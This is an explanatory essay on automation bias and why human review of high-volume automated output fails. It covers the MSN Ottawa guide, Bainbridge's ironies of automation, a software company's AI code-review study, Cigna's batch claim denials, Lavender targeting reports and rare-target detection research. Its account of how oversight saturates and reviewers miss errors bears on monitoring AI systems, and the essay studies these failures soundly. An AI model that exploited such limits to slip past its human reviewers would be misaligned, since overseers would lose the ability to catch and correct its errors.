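# Automation bias and the limits of human review in high-volume automated systems

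## What it means to put a person in charge of checking a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Much of the early research on it concerned aircraft cockpits, where pilots spend long stretches supervising an autopilot. It now also matters in newsrooms, hospitals, benefit offices and software companies, where programs produce text, decisions, code or alerts in bulk and employees have to catch the errors. Many of these organisations rely on a "human in the loop", a person who must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Outsiders who hear the phrase learn that someone checks the output, but not how long that person has for each item or how many errors get past.

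### The Ottawa travel guide

In August 2023 MSN, Microsoft's news site, published a guide to the sights of Ottawa. The guide listed the Ottawa Food Bank third among places to visit and advised readers to "consider going into it on an empty stomach". Readers mocked the guide on social media, and Microsoft deleted it. CBS News' *Microsoft pulls computer-generated article that recommended tourists visit the Ottawa Food Bank* quoted a spokesperson who said the company was investigating how the guide had "made it through our review process".

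Jeff Jones, a senior director at Microsoft, soon attributed the problem to "human error" in a statement that appears in Windows Central's *Microsoft blames human error, not AI*. He said that "algorithmic techniques with human review" had produced the guide. He denied that a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) or any other AI system had generated it, or that an "unsupervised AI" had published it.

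A person had made a mistake, but it is unclear at what task. Jones mentioned "content editors" without describing their work. Engadget's *Microsoft retracts AI-written article advising tourists to visit a food bank* pointed out that the guide's only byline was "Microsoft Travel". The guide had appeared on Microsoft Start, a news service that promised on its web page "human oversight" of algorithms that sorted through hundreds of thousands of items from partner publishers. That sounds more like supervising a sorting process than reading each article. A former MSN editor told CNN that her job had been to curate stories as part of a close editorial team. Microsoft would not tell CNN how many human editors, if any, still did that work.

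Some observers doubted that anyone had reviewed the guide. Samantha Koziara, the food bank's communications manager, told The Verge that the "empty stomach" line "didn't pass by a (human) editor", as CBS News reported. Nathan McAlone of Business Insider suspected the same, according to HKCERT's *Microsoft AI suggests food bank as a cannot miss tourist spot*, because he had found a string of similar articles. One explained to visitors to Montreal what a hamburger is. Another advised people looking for photogenic spots in Tokyo to "eat Wagyu beef". This is suggestive, but both critics were inferring the process from the published text, which could look the same whether a reviewer skimmed it or nobody reviewed it.

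The writer Cory Doctorow came closer to taking Microsoft at its word. In *Supervised AI isn't*, an essay published on Pluralistic the same month, he read the statement as an admission that an AI had written the guide and the person supervising it had made a mistake. That reading is hard to reconcile with Jones's flat denial that an AI system was involved. But the reviewer's job of checking bulk output is much the same whether a language model or a simpler program assembled it.

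Microsoft has since defined the reviewer's role in its *MSN AI content policy*, which requires publishers that supply MSN to guarantee by contract that they will send no unreviewed AI-generated content. An article written from a single prompt is banned if nobody reviews it, but becomes permissible "AI-assisted" content once a person has "reviewed, approved, and/or edited" it. Microsoft asks publishers to take the same care as with any other publication and recommends a byline that names the accountable human. It sets no standard for how closely the person must read or how many errors they should catch, so a publisher could meet the definition with a careful edit or a single click.

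### The errors a reviewer can make

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the two most common forms of automation bias. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. An editor at a travel site makes a commission error if they doubt the food bank entry in a guide but approve the guide anyway because the software marked it ready to publish. They make an omission error if the software highlights suspect passages and they never read the food bank entry because it isn't highlighted.

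Complacency means checking a machine less often than its real error rate warrants. Kahn and colleagues include it in automation bias, which they define broadly as over-reliance on an automated system, including a drop in vigilance. Researchers had more often kept the two apart, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that tried to explain both with one model of attention. Separate terms are useful even if the causes overlap, because an editor with automation bias may look, see something odd and still defer to the machine, while a complacent editor does not look.

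Some missed errors involve neither. An editor with thirty seconds for each article will overlook things no matter how little they trust the software. Nobody outside Microsoft knows enough about the Ottawa guide to say which of these failures occurred, if a reviewer saw it at all.

Two further terms describe how well a checker, human or software, performs. The miss rate is the share of real errors that the checker fails to detect. A false alarm is a warning given when nothing is wrong. Suppose a site's software writes 1,000 guides, and 20 of them contain a serious error. The editor stops 15 of the 20 and, out of caution, also stops 30 sound ones. The miss rate is 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent, and there are 30 false alarms. The site publishes the remaining 955 guides, of which 5 are bad. A manager who looks only at the published guides sees that more than 99 per cent are free of serious errors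 and may conclude that the editor is excellent, even though the editor missed a quarter of the serious errors.

For the same reason, a miss rate can't be calculated from the embarrassing Microsoft articles. They are only a partial count of the misses, and the calculation also requires the number of errors that reviewers caught, which Microsoft has not published. A miss rate also means little without the false alarms, since an editor could avoid every miss by rejecting every guide. Kahn and colleagues, discussing harm that came from a bias against an automated naval weapons system, make the related point that teaching people to distrust the machine changes which errors occur but does not eliminate them.

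### Approving, watching and taking over

People use "human in the loop" to describe at least three jobs. Kahn and colleagues use the phrase in the subtitle of a study that covers car drivers, airline pilots and missile crews, who do quite different things. The easiest way to tell the jobs apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

One job is to approve each item before it takes effect. The machine drafts an article or recommends a decision, and a person must accept it. If the person does nothing, a queue builds up. The reviewer needs time for every item, a standard to judge it by, and the authority to refuse it. Only this job fits the strict definition of a human in the loop.

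Another job is to watch a running process. The machine acts by itself while the person looks for signs of trouble, and if the person does nothing, the process continues, errors included. Drivers who use today's assistance systems have this job. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, the person is still the driver at Levels 1 and 2, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. In practice, drivers' attention wanders. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested its Autopilot system in 2016 and grew so comfortable that he drove past his exits while "immersed in emails or calls".

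The remaining job is to take over when the machine fails or signals that it needs help. At Level 3 of the same scale, the car drives until it signals the driver to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 it never needs a person to intervene. Someone who takes over must be able to do the work by hand and to understand the state of the process in the time available. If that person does nothing or does the wrong thing, the failure continues.

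An organisation can promise one of these jobs and staff for another. Jones's "human review" suggests that someone approved the Ottawa guide, while the "human oversight" on the Microsoft Start page suggests that someone watched the system that selected content. One job can also degrade into another without any change in the official procedure. Doctorow describes a worker whose task is to "review every machine decision and press the green button if it's correct", and who ends up just pressing the button because the machine is nearly always right. That worker still officially approves each item, but is at best watching them go by.

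### Bainbridge's "impossible task"

The best-known account of why these jobs are hard is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her paper came out four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) recounts that managers, designers and regulators called for human operators to be removed from such systems after investigators found that operator errors had contributed to the accident. Bainbridge argued that automation would not get rid of the problem of the human operator and might enlarge it.

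Bainbridge starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. Designers make errors too, and those errors can be a major source of trouble in a plant, though Bainbridge admits that figures are hard to get because the people who hold them are reluctant to publish. The designer also leaves the operator whatever tasks he or she cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that comes with little support. These tasks consist of watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

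Taking over from automation requires skills that the operator has stopped using. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and in few moves, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the plant fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who has not been running the process also lacks a feel for its current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. An emergency leaves no time for this, and it is also when the process behaves strangely and the operator most needs to be above average. In her view, this weakness was hidden in early automated plants because the people watching them had once run them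 by hand. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a recent essay by a software practitioner, applies the point to people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The essay acknowledges that the loss of skill is not yet visible among people who took up such tools only months earlier, so its claim is more a forecast than a finding.

Bainbridge thinks watching a machine is harder than it looks, because people cannot keep up effective attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to spot the rare faults. She calls it a more serious irony that the operator is asked to make sure the automatic system is doing its job well, when the company installed it because it does that job better than the operator.

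Her reasoning from there takes three steps:

1. If the decisions can be fully specified, a computer makes them faster than a person, takes more factors into account and applies more exact criteria. A person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules.
2. The person can only judge from a level above, by asking whether the computer's decisions look acceptable.
3. If the company uses the computer because human judgement is not good enough for these decisions, the person has no sound basis for calling one acceptable and another not. Bainbridge concludes that the monitor has "an impossible task".

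The conclusion depends on both "ifs". When Strauch restates the argument, he keeps only the later one, which makes the claim sound more general than it is. Bainbridge limits the claim about speed and precision to decisions that can be fully specified, such as setting a valve by a fixed formula from temperature and pressure. She also limits it to checking in real time. An engineer with the records and enough time could work through the same formula and find the fault, and Bainbridge notes that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

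Checking a result can be far easier than producing it. Hardly anyone can factor a very large number by hand, but anyone with patience can multiply the proposed factors together and see whether they give the original number. When a result can be tested this way, a reviewer can catch a machine's errors even if the machine is better at the task.

The argument barely applies to the Ottawa guide. Nobody has written a complete rule for what belongs on a list of tourist sights, an ordinary reader can judge that better than Microsoft's software did, and an article can wait an hour. An editor with time to read the guide could have checked it, so the problem must have been attention, workload or the absence of any real review. A system that learns from data is an intermediate case. Its developers usually cannot write out the rules it follows, so a reviewer can only ask whether each decision seems acceptable.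 How hard that is depends on whether the reviewer is better at the task than the machine.

Bainbridge argues that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to reach them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point of disagreement. Real checking therefore sacrifices some of the performance the company bought the machine for.

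One broad response is to support the human checker with better displays, regular practice and a manageable workload. *The ironies of automation… still going strong at 30?*, a 2012 conference paper, leans towards this approach, concluding that the more people depend on technology, the more they need skilled and well-practised colleagues as the last line of defence. The other is to let machines do the checking. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry distinguished automatic monitoring from automatic control as early as 1980, and Doctorow has proposed using AI to give a second opinion on human work. Bainbridge saw a place for both approaches, but she also asked who would notice when the alarms meant to relieve the operator of watching stopped working.

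## What happens when output arrives faster than people can review it

A competent, alert reviewer who isn't inclined to defer to the machine can still miss most of its errors when there is too little time for each item. Software can produce ten times as many articles, decisions or code changes at little extra cost, but reviewing them with the same care takes people about ten times as many hours.

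### The arithmetic of a fixed review team

Suppose a team has T seconds of review time and n items to review each day. If the team divides its time evenly, each item gets t = T/n seconds. A share e of the items contains an error, so the machine makes ne errors a day. The number of errors the team catches depends on how likely a reviewer is to find one in t seconds.

Search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects, offers a simple formula. Assume that a reviewer who has not yet found the error has the same small chance of noticing it in every further second. The chance of still not having noticed it then shrinks exponentially, and the chance of detection is:

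d = D(1 − exp(−t/k))

D is the share of errors that the reviewer would find with unlimited time. It is below 1 if there are some kinds of error this reviewer would never spot. The constant k is the number of seconds the reviewer takes to find about 63 per cent of the errors they would ever find, so a slower reviewer has a larger k.

The team therefore catches neD(1 − exp(−T/nk)) errors a day. When n is very large, each item gets so little time that 1 − exp(−T/nk) is almost equal to T/nk. The n's then cancel, and the number caught approaches eDT/k. The team can never catch more than that in a day, however much the machine produces, while the number of errors made keeps rising in proportion to output.

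The table applies this to one reviewer with an eight-hour day (T = 28,800 seconds). It assumes that k is 60 seconds, D is 0.9 and 1 per cent of items contain an error. These values are illustrative, not measurements from a real team.

| Items a day | Seconds per item | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that escape | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 28.8 | 10 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 66% |
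| 10,000 | 2.9 | 100 | 4.2 | 96 | 96% |

In this example, the reviewer can catch at most 4.3 errors a day. Increasing the volume from 1,000 to 10,000 items a day adds 90 errors, and the reviewer catches less than one of them. Keeping the miss rate at 11 per cent with 10,000 items would take 100 reviewers.

A manager could easily overlook this decline because the reviewer reports more errors than before, which looks like better work. The released items also look good, as in the earlier travel site example, because 99 per cent of them would be free of errors even if the reviewer did nothing.

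A more accurate machine helps less if the organisation uses it to produce more. If the error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent while daily output rises from 1,000 to 10,000 items, the machine still makes 10 errors a day. But the reviewer now has 2.9 seconds for each item instead of 28.8, and misses 9.6 of those errors instead of 6.6.

The example is too optimistic about the reviewer, who never tires, never comes to trust the machine too much, and spends no time on false alarms. The reviewer's attention also doesn't depend on how common errors are, whereas real people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). But the example is too pessimistic for a team that knows where errors tend to occur, because all errors in it are equally harmful and equally hard to find, so the reviewer gains nothing by spending longer on risky items.

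The formula also assumes that even the briefest glance has some value, but most documents take a while to open and understand. Suppose this takes the first 10 seconds on each item. A reviewer who tries to look at all 10,000 items then catches nothing. They would catch the most errors, about 2.5 a day, by reading about 700 items for some 41 seconds each and releasing the rest unread. Without the start-up time, they would catch the most by spreading their time over every item. Whether to review everything briefly or skip some items therefore depends on the kind of work.

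### One software company's response

When reviewers cannot keep up, an organisation can let a queue grow, spend less time on each item, or release some items without human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that did all three.

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. The company gave the researchers its code records and logs of AI use, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

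The researchers estimated AI's effect on output by comparing the change in each developer's pull requests after they started using AI tools with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. They could not do this for the supply of review because the whole company shared it. The review figures are therefore only trends over time, and other changes at the company may have contributed to them.

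Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

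As work increased, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This resembles the ceiling in the arithmetic above. But silent approvals are hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or not read it at all.

Pull requests also began to queue. In 2025, the slowest tenth of those merged came to take about 66 hours or more from first commit to merge. That figure then fell because more changes skipped the queue for human review, not because people reviewed faster. Among pull requests that received written comments from a person, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and by the end AI tools reviewed about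 84 per cent of them, up from 19 per cent.

He and colleagues found little sign that code got worse as human review declined, though one would expect it to if review had been keeping bad code out. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91 to 85 per cent, but it would probably have risen if reviewers had stopped refusing anything. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the week after AI-written code was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, once the researchers allowed for how busy the author was. Reviewers didn't go easier on AI-written code either. Pull requests with an AI label were just as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same author, received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to review.

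The AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or human comments may never have kept the worst errors out. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, but either would undermine the assumption that human reviewers are the only safeguard.

The quality measures are also crude. A revert occurs only after someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change, so the count misses undiscovered defects, and neither reverts nor merges show whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. The number of failures can also grow while the rate stays stable. He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026 each developer's reverts rose 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out other harms. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because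 it had many new repositories and did not limit spending on AI tools.

### Approvals that take seconds

Cigna, an American health insurer, designed a claims process that allowed very little time for review. Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and company doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

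At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 PxDx denials over two months come to 100 hours of doctors' time. A later ProPublica report found that Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorization, the approval that insurers require before some expensive treatments. Some Cigna medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, the PxDx denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months.

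Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system at Cigna, told ProPublica that the company had previously paid many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying them. He said that manually reviewing every rejection would mean hiring many more medical directors. So Cigna could afford to reject so many small claims only because the system's human step cost almost nothing. The company had not been overwhelmed by a sudden flood of claims.

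Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code matching, with no artificial intelligence, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that the check came after treatment, so nobody went without care, and that these denials made up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. On its website, Cigna added that the system automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims it checked, that physicians could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that medical directors did review the mismatches. Cigna did not give a different figure for the time per claim in either statement.

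Cigna has a point about the matching, since comparing two codes is the sort of fully specified task that Bainbridge thought computers did better than people. A doctor who repeated the comparison would add nothing. A doctor could add knowledge of the patient, but former employees said the doctors never opened the patient's file. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, challenged Cigna's refusal to pay for his vitamin D test, which had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer who read van Terheyden's medical record overturned it seven months after the test.

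We can't work out from one such case how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. We can't work it out from appeals either, because Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. In a follow-up, ProPublica reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about a fifth of prior authorization denials, and that about 80 per cent of the appealed denials were overturned. Those figures suggest that a second review can change many decisions, but they concern a different process, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

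Reports about the Israeli army describe similarly brief checks on decisions about whom to kill. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers described a program that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched known militants (Meyer, 2024, *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*). At one point it reportedly listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. An excerpt in Longreads (2024) describes an officer who normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the person was male. An officer quoted in The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* approved dozens of targets a day at that pace and claimed to have "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

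The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. In its statement to The Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Meyer notes that Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts.

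Human Rights Watch (2024) found evidence relevant to the first denial. In a presentation in February 2023, the head of data science at the army's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. But the organization could not document when or where the army used its digital tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. The figure for time spent per target therefore still depends on the officers' testimony. That testimony is compatible with the army's directives, since officers may not follow them or may count a very short check as an examination.

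If the testimony is accurate, a shortage of time does not fully explain the 20 seconds spent on each target, since even 90 targets at that pace take only half an hour. The officers gave other reasons, mainly that the list was very long and most of the people on it were unimportant to the army. Human Rights Watch points to a wider tendency to rely too much on fast digital systems under pressure to produce many targets quickly.

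More time on the same check would not have helped much either. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man. In the formula above, D is low because the reviewer is looking for only one kind of error. The officers put the system's accuracy at 90 per cent. If that means one in ten people on the list was not a militant, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 non-militants, and the check would have missed every man among them.

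### Whether more reviewers can solve the problem

Neither case measures how many more errors people miss when they have less time. Patent offices provide better evidence, because examiners get fewer hours for each application after they are promoted. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research which found that promoted examiners search less, grant more patents and grant patents of lower average validity. Promotion may change other things about the job too, but the pattern fits the idea that reviewers become more lenient when hurried.

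Naito states the general condition for review to keep up as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the reviewer time each item needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L stays above C, Naito argues, review becomes nominal, and people sign off on items they have not really scrutinised. The organisation may be slow to find out because it learns only from the errors it detects. As in the table above, the number of detected errors can level off while undetected errors multiply.

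If the review load grows by a steady percentage each year and the team grows by a fixed number of people, the load eventually overtakes the team. The growth rate affects how soon this happens far more than the size of the team does. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30 per cent a year and the team does not otherwise grow, doubling the team postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. A permanent 95 per cent cut in the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

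The calculation is sound, but its premises may not hold. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and no institution's workload grows by 30 per cent a year forever. The argument also applies only where anyone can submit work, growth in review capacity is limited, people remain accountable for errors, and no mechanical test can show whether an item is correct. Patent offices, courts and academic journals fit this description. A hospital that uses AI to help diagnose its own patients does not, because it controls how many cases it accepts.

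There are signs of strain in fields where output arrives faster than people can review it. According to Naito, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month. The trade press attributed the increase to AI-assisted drafting, though one month of data doesn't establish a trend. About one in twenty of the papers that two computer science conferences accepted in 2025, after peer review, contained at least two references that were probably invented. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, restricting submissions rather than adding people to check them.

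A company that runs its own AI tools can slow them down, which gives it more control than a patent office has. The software company that He and colleagues studied could have limited output to the pace of review. Its public target covered only merged pull requests, and silent or automatic approvals raise that number just as careful reviews do. The researchers recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any output target, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer.

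A company has less control over the volume of output when its AI agents deal directly with those of other organisations, because the volume then depends partly on machines it does not run. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines in such systems. An unread article can wait in a queue without doing harm, but if an agent's message takes effect at once, other agents may have acted on it long before a person reads it.

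## Why people miss errors that seldom occur

Unlike the reviewer in the earlier arithmetic, real reviewers get tired and miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Detection falls the longer someone watches for infrequent signals, which is called the vigilance decrement. The higher miss rate for rare errors, called the prevalence effect, can appear even when someone has just started work and has as much time as they want.

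### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they had been on watch, according to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025). To measure the decline, he asked British radar operators to watch a rigged clock for two hours and look for infrequent errors in the sweep of its hand, as Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* describes. Their accuracy dropped markedly within the first half hour. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that researchers have replicated the finding many times. Some later versions of the experiment found a similar drop after only 15 minutes.

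Psychologists still disagree about why people miss rare errors. Some think people exhaust their attention. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) explains that making difficult judgements from a sparse display may be stressful and may use up mental resources that people cannot easily replenish. Others think watching is so undemanding that people get bored and carry on mindlessly.

Experimenters can compare the two accounts by changing the workload. Detection should fall faster with more work if exhaustion is the cause, and with less work if boredom is. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* (2024) cites evidence on both sides. Detection fell faster when people handled more tasks at once, especially if they were short of sleep. But people who described themselves as highly mindless also did worse when targets were infrequent. The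 work may well be both dull and tiring, so managers can't assume that a lighter workload will keep people alert.

Another possibility is that observers can still tell a signal from background noise but become less willing to say that one is there. Recent findings suggest this, according to *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022), a review of why people overlook things in plain view. Much of the older research assumed that observers gradually lose the ability to tell the difference.

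People miss rare targets even when they control how long they look. An editor who must approve an article can therefore still miss rare errors, despite being able to keep the article on the screen until satisfied. Someone watching a moving clock hand or a running process has the added difficulty that looking away at the wrong moment means losing the signal for good.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

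Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of other objects. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16 per cent when 1 in 10 did, and 30 per cent when 1 in 100 did. When tools were rare, participants also decided much faster that none was present. Wolfe's group later repeated the test with realistic X-ray images of luggage. Participants missed 20 per cent of targets when half the bags contained one and 46 per cent when 2 per cent did.

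Still rarer targets may be even harder to catch. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage. Players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have little at stake, and they get less practice at recognising the rarest items. But reviewers also face many kinds of error, each rarer than errors as a whole. About 0.5 per cent of mammograms show cancer, for example, while one sign of it, architectural distortion, appears in fewer than 0.05 per cent.

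Some experiments suggest that the problem is smaller. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty answers, which participants often corrected when allowed to. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, though the task may have been too easy to reveal one.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but did not reliably change their ability to tell targets from other items. The true effect on willingness to report may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. The effect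 was also larger in experiments that told participants after every answer whether they were right. Few reviewers at work get such immediate feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect in the workplace.

### Screeners and radiologists

Training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it among people who had just learned to search luggage. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners looked at X-rays of five sets of bags, and guns, knives and bombs were rare in all but the fourth set. They detected more of the weapons in that set, and still did better in the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

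Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran a more realistic test in the breast screening service of a city hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 extra mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Half showed a visible cancer and half showed none. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported recognising one of the extra mammograms as a test. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

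In the clinic the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers, and in the laboratory they missed 12 per cent of the same ones. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the images contained enough information to detect all 15, and these radiologists had the skill to do it.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less motivated in the laboratory, which would have reduced the difference in miss rates. However, people may concentrate harder for three hours when they know they are being tested. The study can't separate the effect of being tested from the effect of rarity, but it does show that in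 routine work experts can miss cancers they are able to find.

### Why a careful observer reports fewer rare errors

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, explains how rarity can raise the miss rate without any loss of skill. Suppose each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, x. For sound items, x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For faulty items, it follows the same curve centred on a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer reports an error when x exceeds a criterion, c. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then:

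miss rate = Φ(c − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

A higher criterion means fewer false alarms and more misses. The best choice depends on p, the share of items that contain an error. If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the reviewer should simply make as few mistakes as possible:

1. An impression of strength x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one.
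2. Sound items outnumber faulty ones by (1 − p)/p to 1. An error is more likely than not only when the ratio in step 1 exceeds that number.
3. The best criterion is the value of x at which the two numbers are equal, which is c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′.

For a reviewer with d′ = 3, if half the items contain an error, the criterion c is d′/2 = 1.5 and the miss rate is Φ(−1.5), or about 7 per cent. If only 1 per cent contain an error, the criterion rises by ln(99)/3 = 1.53 to 3.03. The miss rate is then Φ(0.03), or about 51 per cent, while the false alarm rate drops from 7 to 0.12 per cent. Since d′ is the same in both cases, the reviewer misses more errors only because they require stronger evidence before reporting one.

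Real people need not match this ideal. Participants in the 2005 experiment missed 30 per cent of targets at 1 per cent prevalence, so they were either more sensitive than this reviewer or shifted their criterion less. The radiologists' results fit the theory only in part. Their average miss and false alarm rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had shifted, d′ would be the same in both places. The difference could be due to chance, because there were only 100 cases, or something else about the clinic may have made the cancers harder to spot.

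Inattention may also explain some of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, prevalence added little to predictions of misses once the researchers had accounted for mind wandering.

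Dewis and colleagues do not attribute the whole effect to mind wandering. Their participants also received no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues found smaller shifts in experiments without feedback, so rarity may have had little direct effect in the Dewis experiment. If the result holds up, boredom contributes to both the prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement.

### When the shift does harm

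Raising the criterion is often sensible. Suppose the reviewer with d′ = 3 checks 100,000 items, of which 1,000 contain an error. Raising the criterion from 1.5 to the higher value increases the number of missed errors from 67 to 513 but reduces false alarms from about 6,600 to about 120, so the total number of mistakes falls by about 90 per cent. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer and is usually right to doubt it.

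If a miss costs K times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes c = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/(pK))/d′. At 1 per cent prevalence, a K of 99 exactly cancels the rarity of errors, so the criterion should return to 1.5 and the miss rate to 7 per cent. Keeping the higher criterion would make the organisation's total cost from mistakes nearly four times as high. But the lower criterion produces about seven false alarms for every error caught, and someone must have time to deal with them.

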